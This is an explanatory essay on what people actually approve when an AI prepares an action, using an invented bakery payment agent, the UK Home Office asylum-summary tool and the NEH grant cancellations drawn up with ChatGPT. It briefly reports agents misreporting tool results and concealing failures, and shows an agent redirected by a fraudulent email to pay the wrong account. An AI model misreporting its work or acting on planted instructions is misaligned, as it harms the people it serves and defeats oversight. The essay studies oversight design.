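# Approving AI-prepared actions from a summary: what the human actually approved

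## What a person approves when an AI prepares the action

Many organisations now let an AI system prepare a decision or an action and ask a person to approve it before it takes effect. This is usually called having a human in the loop. Caseworkers, doctors, insurance reviewers, programmers and finance staff work this way in some settings. The person who approves often sees only a short text that the AI wrote, not the action itself or the documents behind it.

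The arrangement is easiest to see in AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks in several steps by operating other software. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products in everyday use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to allow or refuse individual operations while the agent works. They think the products ask because a task description rarely settles every question that comes up, and only the user knows what they wanted. They also think that most of these approvals work badly, and that users turn into "OK-button machines".

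### One payment in full

In an invented case, a bakery chain buys flour from a mill, and an agent has access to the bakery's mailbox, its accounts and its bank. In early April the mill sends its March invoice for 10,000 kilograms at £1.80 a kilogram, or £18,000. The bakery's purchase order has the same quantity and price. The contract names the mill's bank account, which ends in 4471, and takes 5 per cent off the price of any delivery more than seven days late. The March flour came ten days late.

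An AI agent reads the invoice and the purchase order, fills in a bank transfer and shows the finance manager a message: "Pay the March invoice. Reason: matches the purchase order." The message has two buttons below it, Approve and Reject.

| Term | Meaning | In the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | The original record on which a decision rests | Invoice, purchase order, contract, delivery note |
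| Action | What the system actually carries out, with its exact details | A transfer of £18,000 to the account ending 4471 |
| Summary | A shorter text that stands in for the source material or the action | "Pay the March invoice" |
| Stated reasons | The AI's account of why it proposes the action | "Matches the purchase order" |
| Approval object | What the person had in front of them at the moment of approving | The two short sentences and the buttons |

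The manager has source access if she can open the contract and the exact transfer and has time to read them. If she has 200 payments to approve before lunch, a link to the contract does not give her source access.

### Three gaps

A summary can misstate or omit source material. In the bakery's case, the stated reason is true, since the invoice matches the purchase order. But the delivery was late and the contract entitles the bakery to £900 off, so it owes £17,100. Leaving out the late delivery is a material omission, meaning that the missing fact could have changed the decision. A manager who knew about it would have sent the invoice back.

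A summary can also misstate the action. Suppose the agent found an email, apparently from the mill, with "updated bank details", and filled in an account ending 9026. The message on the screen is still "Pay the March invoice", which is now false because the mill will receive nothing. The same mismatch can occur without fraud. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that agents are known to call real tools with wrong parameters and misreport what the tools returned.

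Finally, the action carried out may differ from the one shown. Suppose the manager has a better screen that shows the amount and account in full, £17,100 to 4471, and she approves. The bank's server times out, and the agent restarts the payment from the mailbox, takes the account number from the email and sends the money to 9026. The bakery's software stored only that she clicked, so nothing stopped the altered transfer. The approval lacked a binding, a technical or legal link that makes it valid only for the exact action shown. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approval prompts, recommends that the screen show the real recipient as recorded by a monitoring program, instead of the agent's paraphrase, and that the system check again if the details change after review.

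The same paper raises a harder case, in which the pending action looks harmless and the problem lies in earlier steps. On Monday the agent copies the account number from the email into the bakery's supplier register. On Friday the screen accurately describes a payment as going "to the account on file". To judge the payment, the manager would need to know what she had allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompts show only part of what is about to happen and nothing about the other two.

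An agent's stated reasons do not close any of these gaps, because they come from the same system that prepared the action. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which an agent's written reasoning did not reflect what drove its behaviour, as well as reports that concealed failures. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe five conditions that must hold between a request and a good outcome: the system understood the request, the person had authority to make it, the rules permit each action, the action ran as expected, and someone observed the result. They write that a fluent explanation from the agent verifies none of these conditions. Verification can come from records the agent did not write, such as a bank receipt or a database entry.

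### The many-to-one argument

It was logically impossible for the manager to catch the wrong account from the summary alone, however careful she was.

The system produces a summary *s(a)* of an action *a*. The manager's way of deciding, *d*, takes whatever is on the screen and returns "approve" or "reject".

1. Let *a* be the transfer to 4471 and *b* the transfer to 9026. Both appear on the screen as "Pay the March invoice", so *s(a)* = *s(b)*.
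2. The manager decides from the summary only. Her answers are therefore *d(s(a))* and *d(s(b))*.
3. The inputs are equal, so the answers are equal. She approves both or rejects both.
4. One transfer is right and the other wrong, so she makes a mistake on exactly one of them, whatever *d* is.

More care would give her a better decision rule *d*, but any *d* gives the same answer to the same input. Tossing a coin does not help either, because both transfers then have the same chance of approval. She could ask to see the file, but nothing on the screen would prompt her to, so she would have to ask equally often for the good transfer and the bad one.

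Suppose a larger firm has 1,000 such payments, all summarised in the same words, of which 990 go to the right account and 10 to a wrong one. If the manager approves everything, 10 bad payments leave the bank. If she rejects one in ten, she can expect to stop 1 bad payment and hold up 99 good ones, however carefully she chooses, because the summaries are identical. The expected ratio is 99 to 1 at any rate of rejection. If holding up a good payment costs £20 in staff time, each bad payment she stops costs £1,980 in delays. If a misdirected payment loses the firm more than that, as one of £18,000 would, her best policy is to reject all 1,000, which amounts to refusing to decide from the summary.

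If the screen also shows the last four digits of the account beside those of the account last paid, the 10 bad payments look different from the other 990. A careful manager can then stop all 10, though a careless one may still approve them.

The same argument applies to source material. A file showing a late delivery and a file showing a punctual one could both be summarized as "matches the purchase order", and the account digits don't reveal the missing £900. The original message fits four transfers, because there are two possible amounts and two possible accounts, and only one of the four is correct.

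The argument assumes that the manager knows only what is on the screen, but a manager who remembers that the flour store was empty in March has her own evidence. It is also not an objection to all summaries. Every summary makes some different cases look the same, which does harm when those cases call for different decisions. It doesn't matter, for example, if two invoices that differ only in typeface have the same summary. How often summaries hide differences that matter is an empirical question, and the answer differs a good deal between flour invoices and asylum claims.

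### Uninformed and careless approvals

An approval is uninformed when the fact that would have changed the decision was not in the approval object and the person had no real chance to look it up. It is careless when the fact was there and the person did not take it in.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a philosophical account of supervision, supports the distinction between uninformed and careless approvers. It sets four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively. She must be able to change the outcome (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), control her own conduct, including her attention (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). An uninformed approver lacks epistemic access because of what the system showed her. A careless one usually fails on self-control or intentions, and ends up ignorant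 as a result. The two look identical in a log but need different remedies, since a fuller screen helps the uninformed approver and may well make the careless one worse. Zhu and Cai point out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail, while an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The command was on the screen, so those who approved it were careless rather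 than uninformed. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most such prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. These two facts less easily explain why refusals fell over the course of a session.

Automation bias, the well-studied tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, contributes to results like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on automated aids, distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. In an omission error, the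 person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when the agent does not mention the new account number and the manager does not notice it. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when the manager pays in full despite having the delivery note on her desk. The review found the bias in both novices and experts, and found that training and instructions do not prevent it. The behaviour is partly reasonable, since a manager whose agent has been right 300 times can put her attention to better use elsewhere. The next payment may still be wrong.

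Another difficulty is that approval screens show the AI's proposal first. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring, the finding that people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view.

Habituation means responding less to something as it is repeated. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 students who installed phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had tested them on the list. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, refusals of risky apps fell from 87 to 55 per cent. When the warnings looked different each time, refusals fell only to 76 per cent. The warnings named the forbidden permission in both groups, so this too was carelessness, and changing the design prevented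 a good part of the loss. Attention also partly recovered after a day without warnings.

### What the approval is for

Whether an approval failed depends on its purpose, which the people who require it seldom specify. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine reasons why a policymaker might want a person involved in an automated decision, from correcting errors to preserving jobs. When a person approves a single prepared action, the four most important purposes are to catch errors, give consent, assign responsibility and satisfy a rule.

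Most people think of the human reviewer's job as catching errors, and that job is judged by its results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan state system that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, and 44 per cent were wrong when a human had reviewed them. If the two sets of cases were alike, the reviewers caught many errors but still approved many false accusations.

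Consent can be valid even when the decision is poor. If the manager sees "£18,000 to 4471" and agrees, she has consented to that transfer, although she has overpaid by £900. If she sees only "Pay the March invoice", it is hard to argue that she consented to a payment to 9026. Consent to an action therefore depends mostly on seeing exactly what the action is, but she would need the contract to catch the overpayment.

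An approval click gives an organisation someone to hold responsible, but that person may not deserve the blame. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, people are morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so a manager who had no way to see the account number is not responsible if it was wrong. Institutions do not always follow this reasoning. Crootof and colleagues recount the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, in which ten sailors died. The captain had put a new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let steering control pass between stations unnoticed. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong one. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. People's own sense of responsibility seems to match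 what they could know and do. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash that followed, than overseers who had one.

An approval can satisfy a rule without serving any of its other purposes. If the bakery requires a manager's sign-off on payments above £10,000, a click meets the requirement whatever the screen showed. Crootof and colleagues call this a "stand-in" role, in which the human serves as proof that something has been done. Lawmakers have begun to ask for more. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) highlights an unusual provision that providers must enable the people who oversee such systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning on the manager's screen might go some way towards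 meeting that duty but, judging by the 2010 review, would not do much to reduce the bias.

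## Asylum interviews summarised for British caseworkers

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides who receives asylum in the United Kingdom. Claimants explain in an interview, often through an interpreter, what happened to them and what they fear if they go back. A caseworker reads the transcript and the other evidence and grants or refuses protection. Since April 2026, caseworkers have also had an AI-written summary of the interview.

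Unlike the bakery's payment agent, this system proposes no action, and the caseworker makes the decision herself. But if the summary leaves out a fact and she does not find it in the transcript, she may refuse asylum to someone who has good reason to fear going home.

### What the tool does

Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) presents the Asylum Case Summarisation tool as a way for caseworkers to get to know a case, or recall one, more quickly. The tool passes the transcript to a large language model, which returns a short summary. The Home Office designed the tool as an aid and does not allow caseworkers to decide a claim using it alone.

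The tool went live on 27 April 2026. Alex Norris, then the minister for asylum, gave the date in a written answer to Parliament that the website Parallel Parliament republished as *Asylum* (2026). Much of what outsiders know about its use since then comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The group, a British digital rights organisation, campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. Its six-month investigation drew on ministers' answers to written questions from two members of Parliament, two ministers' letters and six replies to freedom of information requests. It found that all asylum caseworkers now have the tool, and that the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service.

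According to Illingworth's newsletter article *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), which also draws on the freedom of information replies, the Home Office has referred in public only to "a Large Language Model". GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might make fewer mistakes on the same transcripts. The Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what to put in a summary. Without it, nobody outside the Home Office can tell whether a missing fact is the model's error or the result of an instruction to be brief.

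### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tried the tool in two of its decision-making units, which it picked because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used summaries and 15 worked without them. In September and October, 45 used summaries and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

Based on times caseworkers reported themselves, those with a summary got through the transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent. That implies about 72 minutes per transcript without the tool and 49 with it.

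Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

The Home Office then surveyed the people who had used the tool. Only 26 of the 60 in the first phase replied, and the Home Office discarded the second phase's replies because there were six. Of the 26, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65 per cent wanted to keep using it. But only 42 per cent, or 11 people, thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23 per cent, or six people, were not fully confident in its contents.

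One likely reason is that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the whole transcript for the passage it was based on.

The Home Office checked a sample of decisions from both groups using Calibre, its system for recording quality assessments. A similar share passed in each group, and the assessors traced none of the failures to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not changed the quality of decisions.

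### What the pilot could not detect

With only 95 comparison cases, a "similar" result is weak evidence that the tool did not harm decisions. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, the report of the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that quality checks rated just 51 per cent of asylum decisions satisfactory in the year to March 2025, which includes the pilot. Even if the Home Office had assessed all 429 logged cases instead of a sample, the tool would have had to lower the satisfactory share from 51 per cent to about 35 per cent for the comparison to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm.

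The worst errors are rarer and so harder still to detect. Checkers put 7 per cent of decisions that year in the lowest category, where the outcome was probably wrong. That share would have had to more than double for the pilot to have a good chance of showing the rise. The Home Office made 115,394 initial decisions in the year to June 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Whistleblower says asylum system riddled with fraud, 'almost no aspect' works properly*. If the tool affected all of them, even a much smaller rise of one extra wrong decision in a hundred would mean about 1,150 more people a year with the wrong outcome.

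The pilot also differed from what caseworkers now have, because specialists had already removed the summaries they thought were bad. The finding on decision quality therefore applies to the tool combined with a human check of every summary. It does not show how well caseworkers decide when the bad 9 per cent reach them.

The Home Office checked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 users after the second phase. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because a caseworker misled by an omission would not know it. There were also too few cases to test whether outcomes changed for particular groups of claimants, apart from the most common nationality. The Home Office acknowledged several of these limits and described the results as an indication only. It recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout and running a larger evaluation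 afterwards.

### Checks since the rollout

Specialists no longer read every summary before use. Illingworth, citing the freedom of information replies, reports that specialists have checked 203 summaries since the rollout. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22 per cent) failed.

That leaves 19 summaries. Any summary that a specialist fails or flags goes to a second review, and 56 had been through one, 11 more than had failed the first. Those 11 were probably among the 19, flagged but not failed, which would leave eight with no stated outcome. The second reviewers failed 30 of the 56. The gap between the first and second verdicts suggests that the result depends a good deal on who marks the summaries. Even if only those 30 count, 15 per cent of the sample failed, compared with 9 per cent in the pilot.

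In the pilot, a summary could be removed for missing information. The current marking form has five criteria, but a summary fails only if a specialist finds it not useful for understanding the case or scores it 2 or lower for consistency with the transcript. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not fail the summary.

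In an invented example, a claimant tells the interviewer that police came to his house twice, and that on the second visit they took away his brother, who has not been seen since. The summary reads: "The claimant fears arrest because he took part in opposition protests. Police have visited his home." Both sentences are consistent with the transcript, and a caseworker who reads them knows what the claim is about. The summary can pass, although it omits the brother's disappearance, the best evidence of what might happen to the man if he returned. A specialist could decide that this omission made the summary useless as an introduction to the case, but the rules don't require that.

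| | 2024 pilot | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries specialists checked | All of them, before use | 203 |
| Grounds for failing one | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for orientation, or consistency score of 2 or lower |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review |
| Consequence | Caseworker never saw it | Second review |

Open Rights Group estimates that specialists checked 0.3 per cent of summaries between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth reaches the same figure by multiplying the department's average of 17,515 cases a month by four, which probably overstates the number of summaries. At the rate of initial decisions in the year to June, caseworkers decided about 30,000 cases between 27 April and the end of July, and the 203 checked summaries would be 0.7 per cent of those. On either estimate,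 more than 99 per cent of summaries had no specialist check.

If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17 and 28 per cent. The pilot's full check stopped bad summaries from reaching caseworkers, but checking a sample does not. At a 22 per cent failure rate, caseworkers had received about 7,000 to 15,000 summaries by the end of July that the Home Office's specialists would have failed.

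Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth attributes the low number to the inbox, since voluntary reporting always misses a lot. The number would also be low if few caseworkers compared the summary with the transcript.

### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

The Home Office's defence depends on the caseworker reading the original. Norris told Parliament in April that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted. Replying to an earlier report from Open Rights Group, the department said that trained specialists make the decisions, and that it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* cites the Guardian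 for this reply.

Critics doubt that caseworkers do the reading as described. In the briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026), a campaigner at Open Rights Group and a colleague at SOAS University of London, point out that no rule requires caseworkers to check the AI's output against the original. This is compatible with what Norris said, because a caseworker may read both texts without comparing them. If she reads the summary first, it will shape what she looks for in the transcript.

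Illingworth's objection concerns the 23-minute saving. The pilot measured the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves that time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. Ministers cannot easily claim both that the tool saves this time and that caseworkers read as much as before.

The argument is strong but not conclusive, because people can read a document faster once they know what it is about. The summary may also replace a second reading rather than the first. Users in the pilot described it as a refresher, and in the inspector's survey 73 per cent of caseworkers said that their unit always or often followed an "interview-decide" model, in which the officer who conducts the interview also decides the claim. An officer who heard the claimant's story can notice if the summary omits something, such as a brother the claimant mentioned.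 This protection is lost when a caseworker leaves with cases undecided, because someone who never met the claimants has to take them over. Tuckett reports that caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42 per cent a year, typically after about 11 months.

Comments from some pilot users also favour the critics. These users said they saved very little time because the summary gave no references, which suggests they were looking things up in the transcript. If so, the people who checked the summary most carefully saved the least time, and the average saving came largely from everyone else.

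The inspector's report also describes heavy pressure on caseworkers to work fast. In the survey, 84 per cent of them said that senior managers prioritised quantity, 2 per cent said quality, and 86 per cent disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Under this pressure, a caseworker is likely to spend the 23 minutes on the next claim. If her targets leave no time for a full reading, she lacks source access even with the transcript to hand, and her decision is closer to uninformed than careless.

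The quality check that ministers cite would not show whether caseworkers read the transcripts in full. Illingworth reports that Norris pointed in a June letter to a monthly check on whether caseworkers read all the evidence, and that his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the check does not cover the summaries. An assessor may catch a decision that ignores a whole document, but would find it much harder to tell from a finished decision that the caseworker skimmed a page of the transcript because the summary had not mentioned what was on it.

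The Home Office could run a direct test on past cases by removing one important fact from some summaries and counting how many caseworkers still took it into account. The published evaluation contains no such test. Anthropic's research vendor used the same idea when it planted a dangerous command among a programmer's permission prompts.

### What the claimant can see and correct

Claimants may correct the transcript of their interview, but they do not receive the summary. Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office does not specifically notify them that AI was used in their case.

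The claimant is best placed to find an omission. A caseworker who reads only the summary cannot tell that the brother is missing from it, just as the bakery's manager could not see the wrong account number. The claimant, who lost his brother, would notice in seconds. He could also catch mistakes that came from interpretation. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that using a model to summarise interviews with people whose first language is not English adds further risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation.

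A claimant who is refused can still appeal and rely on the transcript. But he will not know that a summary existed, so he cannot argue that it misled the caseworker. Instead, he has to use the refusal letter to show that the caseworker overlooked something he said. An appeal is also a slow way to correct an error he could have pointed out before the decision.

In March 2026, a month before the summaries went to all caseworkers, Open Rights Group published a joint legal opinion it had commissioned on the two AI tools that the Home Office uses in asylum cases. The opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, starts from the caseworker's legal duty to consider all the material facts when she decides whether a claimant's fear of persecution is well founded. The lawyers' main concern is that the tools write new text instead of indexing the original, and so may leave out facts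 that the law requires her to consider. They also object that a caseworker cannot cross-reference the summary with its source.

From there the opinion argues along several lines:

- Data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. A claimant who cannot see the summary cannot use that right, which may put the Home Office in breach.
- Public bodies must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they act, which lawyers call the Tameside duty after a 1976 case. EIN, an immigration law website, reports the opinion's view that the Home Office risks breaching this duty if it does not properly assess how accurate the tools are and how they affect decisions.
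- Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. The lawyers found no adequate assessment of whether the tools discriminate.
- The government's AI Playbook, its own guidance to departments, calls for meaningful human control and proper assurance. The opinion concludes that the Home Office is failing to follow it in significant respects, or that there are serious concerns that it is.

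The Playbook is guidance, so breaking it is not automatically unlawful, though the lawyers think courts would take it into account in applying the general law. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office later confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots took place in 2024, before the February 2025 Playbook, but both full rollouts came after it.

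The opinion concludes that the Home Office's conduct is likely to be unlawful, but an opinion carries less weight than a judgment. A campaign group paid for it, and the lawyers worked only from public information. The Home Office's best answer in court would be that the caseworker has the transcript and must read it. A judge would have to decide how much weight to give that requirement if caseworkers don't have time to meet it during the working day. British and other courts have considered a similar question in cases where ministers relied on briefs that left out facts, and recent legislation includes a test of whether a human's involvement in an automated decision was meaningful.

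Showing claimants the summary would be a fairly easy remedy, since it is short and they already have a chance to correct the transcript. The summary would need translating, and some claimants would contest wording that made no difference. But the Home Office would have a check on every summary, which it has not had since the pilot.

### The inspector and the invented country note

Open Rights Group has asked the Home Office to request that the Independent Chief Inspector inspect the two tools, but no inspection had taken place by October 2026. The inspector's last review of asylum casework ended in December 2025, before the rollout, and covered AI in one paragraph. Only 6 of the 252 caseworkers who answered the survey's question on AI had used the summarisation tool.

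Tuckett found that caseworkers had used general-purpose chatbots where the rules forbid it. Inspectors saw evidence of Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews, and managers said they had dealt with these instances. In the survey, 38 caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones in interviews or decisions.

This is relevant to a refusal that the press reported in July 2026. A Moroccan woman had sought asylum with her child. According to The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use After Fake Evidence Cited*, she described a forced marriage as a child, rape and years of violence, and feared that her husband would kill her if she went back. The Home Office refused her claim, citing a July 2021 country policy and information note that supposedly showed Morocco offered enough protection to women in her position. According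 to *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026), an article on the Moroccan news site Bladi.net, a senior judge found that the note had probably never existed.

The summarisation tool probably did not invent the country note, because it works on interview transcripts. Country notes are reports on conditions in particular countries. The Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use* (2026) explains that one of the department's teams writes them, mainly for the staff who make or defend asylum decisions. The second official tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about these notes, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are known to invent references, but there is no proof that either produced the invented note.

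The Home Office requires anyone who uses Asylum Policy Search to open the full note before relying on it. A caseworker who tried to do the same with an interview summary would have found nothing to open.

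## American humanities grants cancelled from ChatGPT's one-line reasons

In early April 2025 the United States government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. The cancellations came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January. Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, drew up the list of grants to cancel, and Fox used ChatGPT to produce reasons for many of the cancellations.

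British caseworkers are supposed to read the transcript behind the summary, but Fox and Cavanaugh worked from a spreadsheet and never opened the grant applications. The details came out because grantees sued, and the government had to hand over emails and spreadsheets while its officials testified under oath. The judge, McMahon (2026), reconstructed the process from that evidence in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

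### From application to letter

| Document | Who produced it | Who read it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application | The scholar or institution | NEH's reviewers, before the award |
| Short description | Already in the NEH's spreadsheet | Fox and Cavanaugh, by their own account |
| Question to ChatGPT | Fox | Nobody else at the time, as far as the record shows |
| "Yes" or "No" with a brief reason | ChatGPT | Fox, then the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know its origin |
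| List of grants to cancel | Fox | The acting chairman and his colleague Adam Wolfson |
| Termination letter | DOGE staff | The grantee |

Every cancelled grant had been through the NEH's usual process. A panel of outside experts reads the application, staff make a recommendation, and a council of private citizens reviews it before the chair decides. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time.

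In January 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically shut out. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 by its connection to DEI and related subjects, as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March they sent DOGE a spreadsheet of the ratings.

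Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at each project's description, the size of the grant and whether any money was left to pay. Asked whether they had reviewed the applications, he answered, "We did not." They did not look at project websites either. He thought the spreadsheet description was thorough enough. Neither man had worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects before.

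Fox then gave ChatGPT the description of each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a "Yes" or "No" and an explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

He pasted the answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told him that a chatbot had written the reasons. McDonald testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

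McDonald noticed that some of the reasons made no sense. On 1 April he emailed Fox that where the stated reason showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation.

DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them between 1 and 3 April from addresses outside the NEH. McDonald had allowed them to use his name. Fox told him that 1,208 of 1,220 letters to organisations had gone out in one night.

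The letter that McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI or ChatGPT. It gives the President's agenda as a reason and says the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken them. Grantees could not dispute ChatGPT's reason without knowing it existed, and it took months to emerge even in court. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which showed that ChatGPT had been used. After McMahon ordered it to look again, it produced about 3,700 more.

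### What the reasons were worth

A whaling museum had won a grant for exhibits in a new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton. The spreadsheet description mentioned an "inclusive" experience for visitors. ChatGPT's reason for marking the grant was that the museum would "create an inclusive and impactful experience, which is aligned with DEI principles". That reason rests on the word "inclusive", and Fox could not tell from the description what the museum meant by it. McMahon quotes only the description, but the application should have explained the word, which perhaps referred to step-free access or labels that children could follow.

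The second example is a history book, "How the City Became Plastic". According to its description, it covers the plastics industry's efforts between 1950 and 1980 to press American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes in its favour. ChatGPT answered "Yes", summarised the book accurately in one sentence and added "#DEI". Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reports that ChatGPT's analysis consisted only of the hashtag. The record also contains the summary sentence, but that sentence doesn't connect plastics to DEI, so the hashtag is still unexplained. Anyone who read the reason with moderate attention would have caught the mistake, without needing the details of sources and methods in the application.

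The whaling museum's case is therefore closer to an uninformed decision and the plastics case to a careless one. But in both, Fox and Cavanaugh chose to look at as little as they did. One of Trump's executive orders required agencies to give DOGE full access to their unclassified records, and DOGE set the pace. Fox wrote to McDonald on 31 March that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald.

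McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancellation, and supplied them. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, but nobody tested this explanation, and ChatGPT answered "No" to some descriptions. The question's wording, "relate at all", may be enough to explain the results, because nearly everything in the humanities relates to some group of people and Fox had left ChatGPT to decide what DEI covered.

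### Why the reasons counted as the government's own

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts. She found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

- The First Amendment protects free speech. The government does not have to fund anyone's scholarship, and a new administration may set new priorities for future grants. But it may not withdraw a grant because it dislikes the views it associates with the project. McMahon found that DOGE had done this with DEI, and had also penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration.
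- The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to treat people equally. DOGE had used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to pick out grants. Before turning to ChatGPT, Fox had searched the descriptions for a list of words that included "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay".
- Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chair and gave DOGE none. The third ground would apply whatever DOGE's reasons had been.

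The government argued that any discrimination in the classifications was ChatGPT's doing. Its lawyers said Fox had used the chatbot only to "bring out the context" of the grants, and Fox himself called its answers an "intermediary step". This was a serious argument because the first two grounds depend on why the officials acted. If they had treated the answers as background and then decided for other reasons, the "DEI Rationale" column would be much weaker evidence of their motives.

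McMahon rejected the defence because of how Fox and Cavanaugh had worked. DOGE chose the tool and wrote the question, which contained the test that the grants had to pass. Fox then copied the answers into the lists from which DOGE made its selection. Neither he nor the government could name any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. In McMahon's words, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files invented case citations and blames the chatbot.

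In his testimony, Fox had also endorsed some of ChatGPT's reasons. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans after the Civil War. ChatGPT had marked the grant because the massacre affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed that this made it DEI, explaining that the film was "focused on a singular race".

The officials' copying of ChatGPT's reasons matters more for other cases than their endorsement of those reasons, because officials will seldom defend a machine's reasons so frankly under oath. On McMahon's reasoning, an official who acts on an AI's reason without checking it is as answerable for that reason as if he had written it. The ruling depends on what the officials did with ChatGPT's answer, not on whether the stated reason reflects how ChatGPT arrived at "Yes", which nobody knows. An official who reads the file, rejects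 some of the AI's suggestions and records his own reasons would be in a different position, but the ruling does not settle how much checking would be enough.

Ascher concludes that a language model is a tool, and that agencies should use one only where accountable officials can meaningfully review its work. He also points out that the ChatGPT exchange gave the court unusually blunt evidence of motive. Two officials crossing out grants by hand might have left no written reasons.

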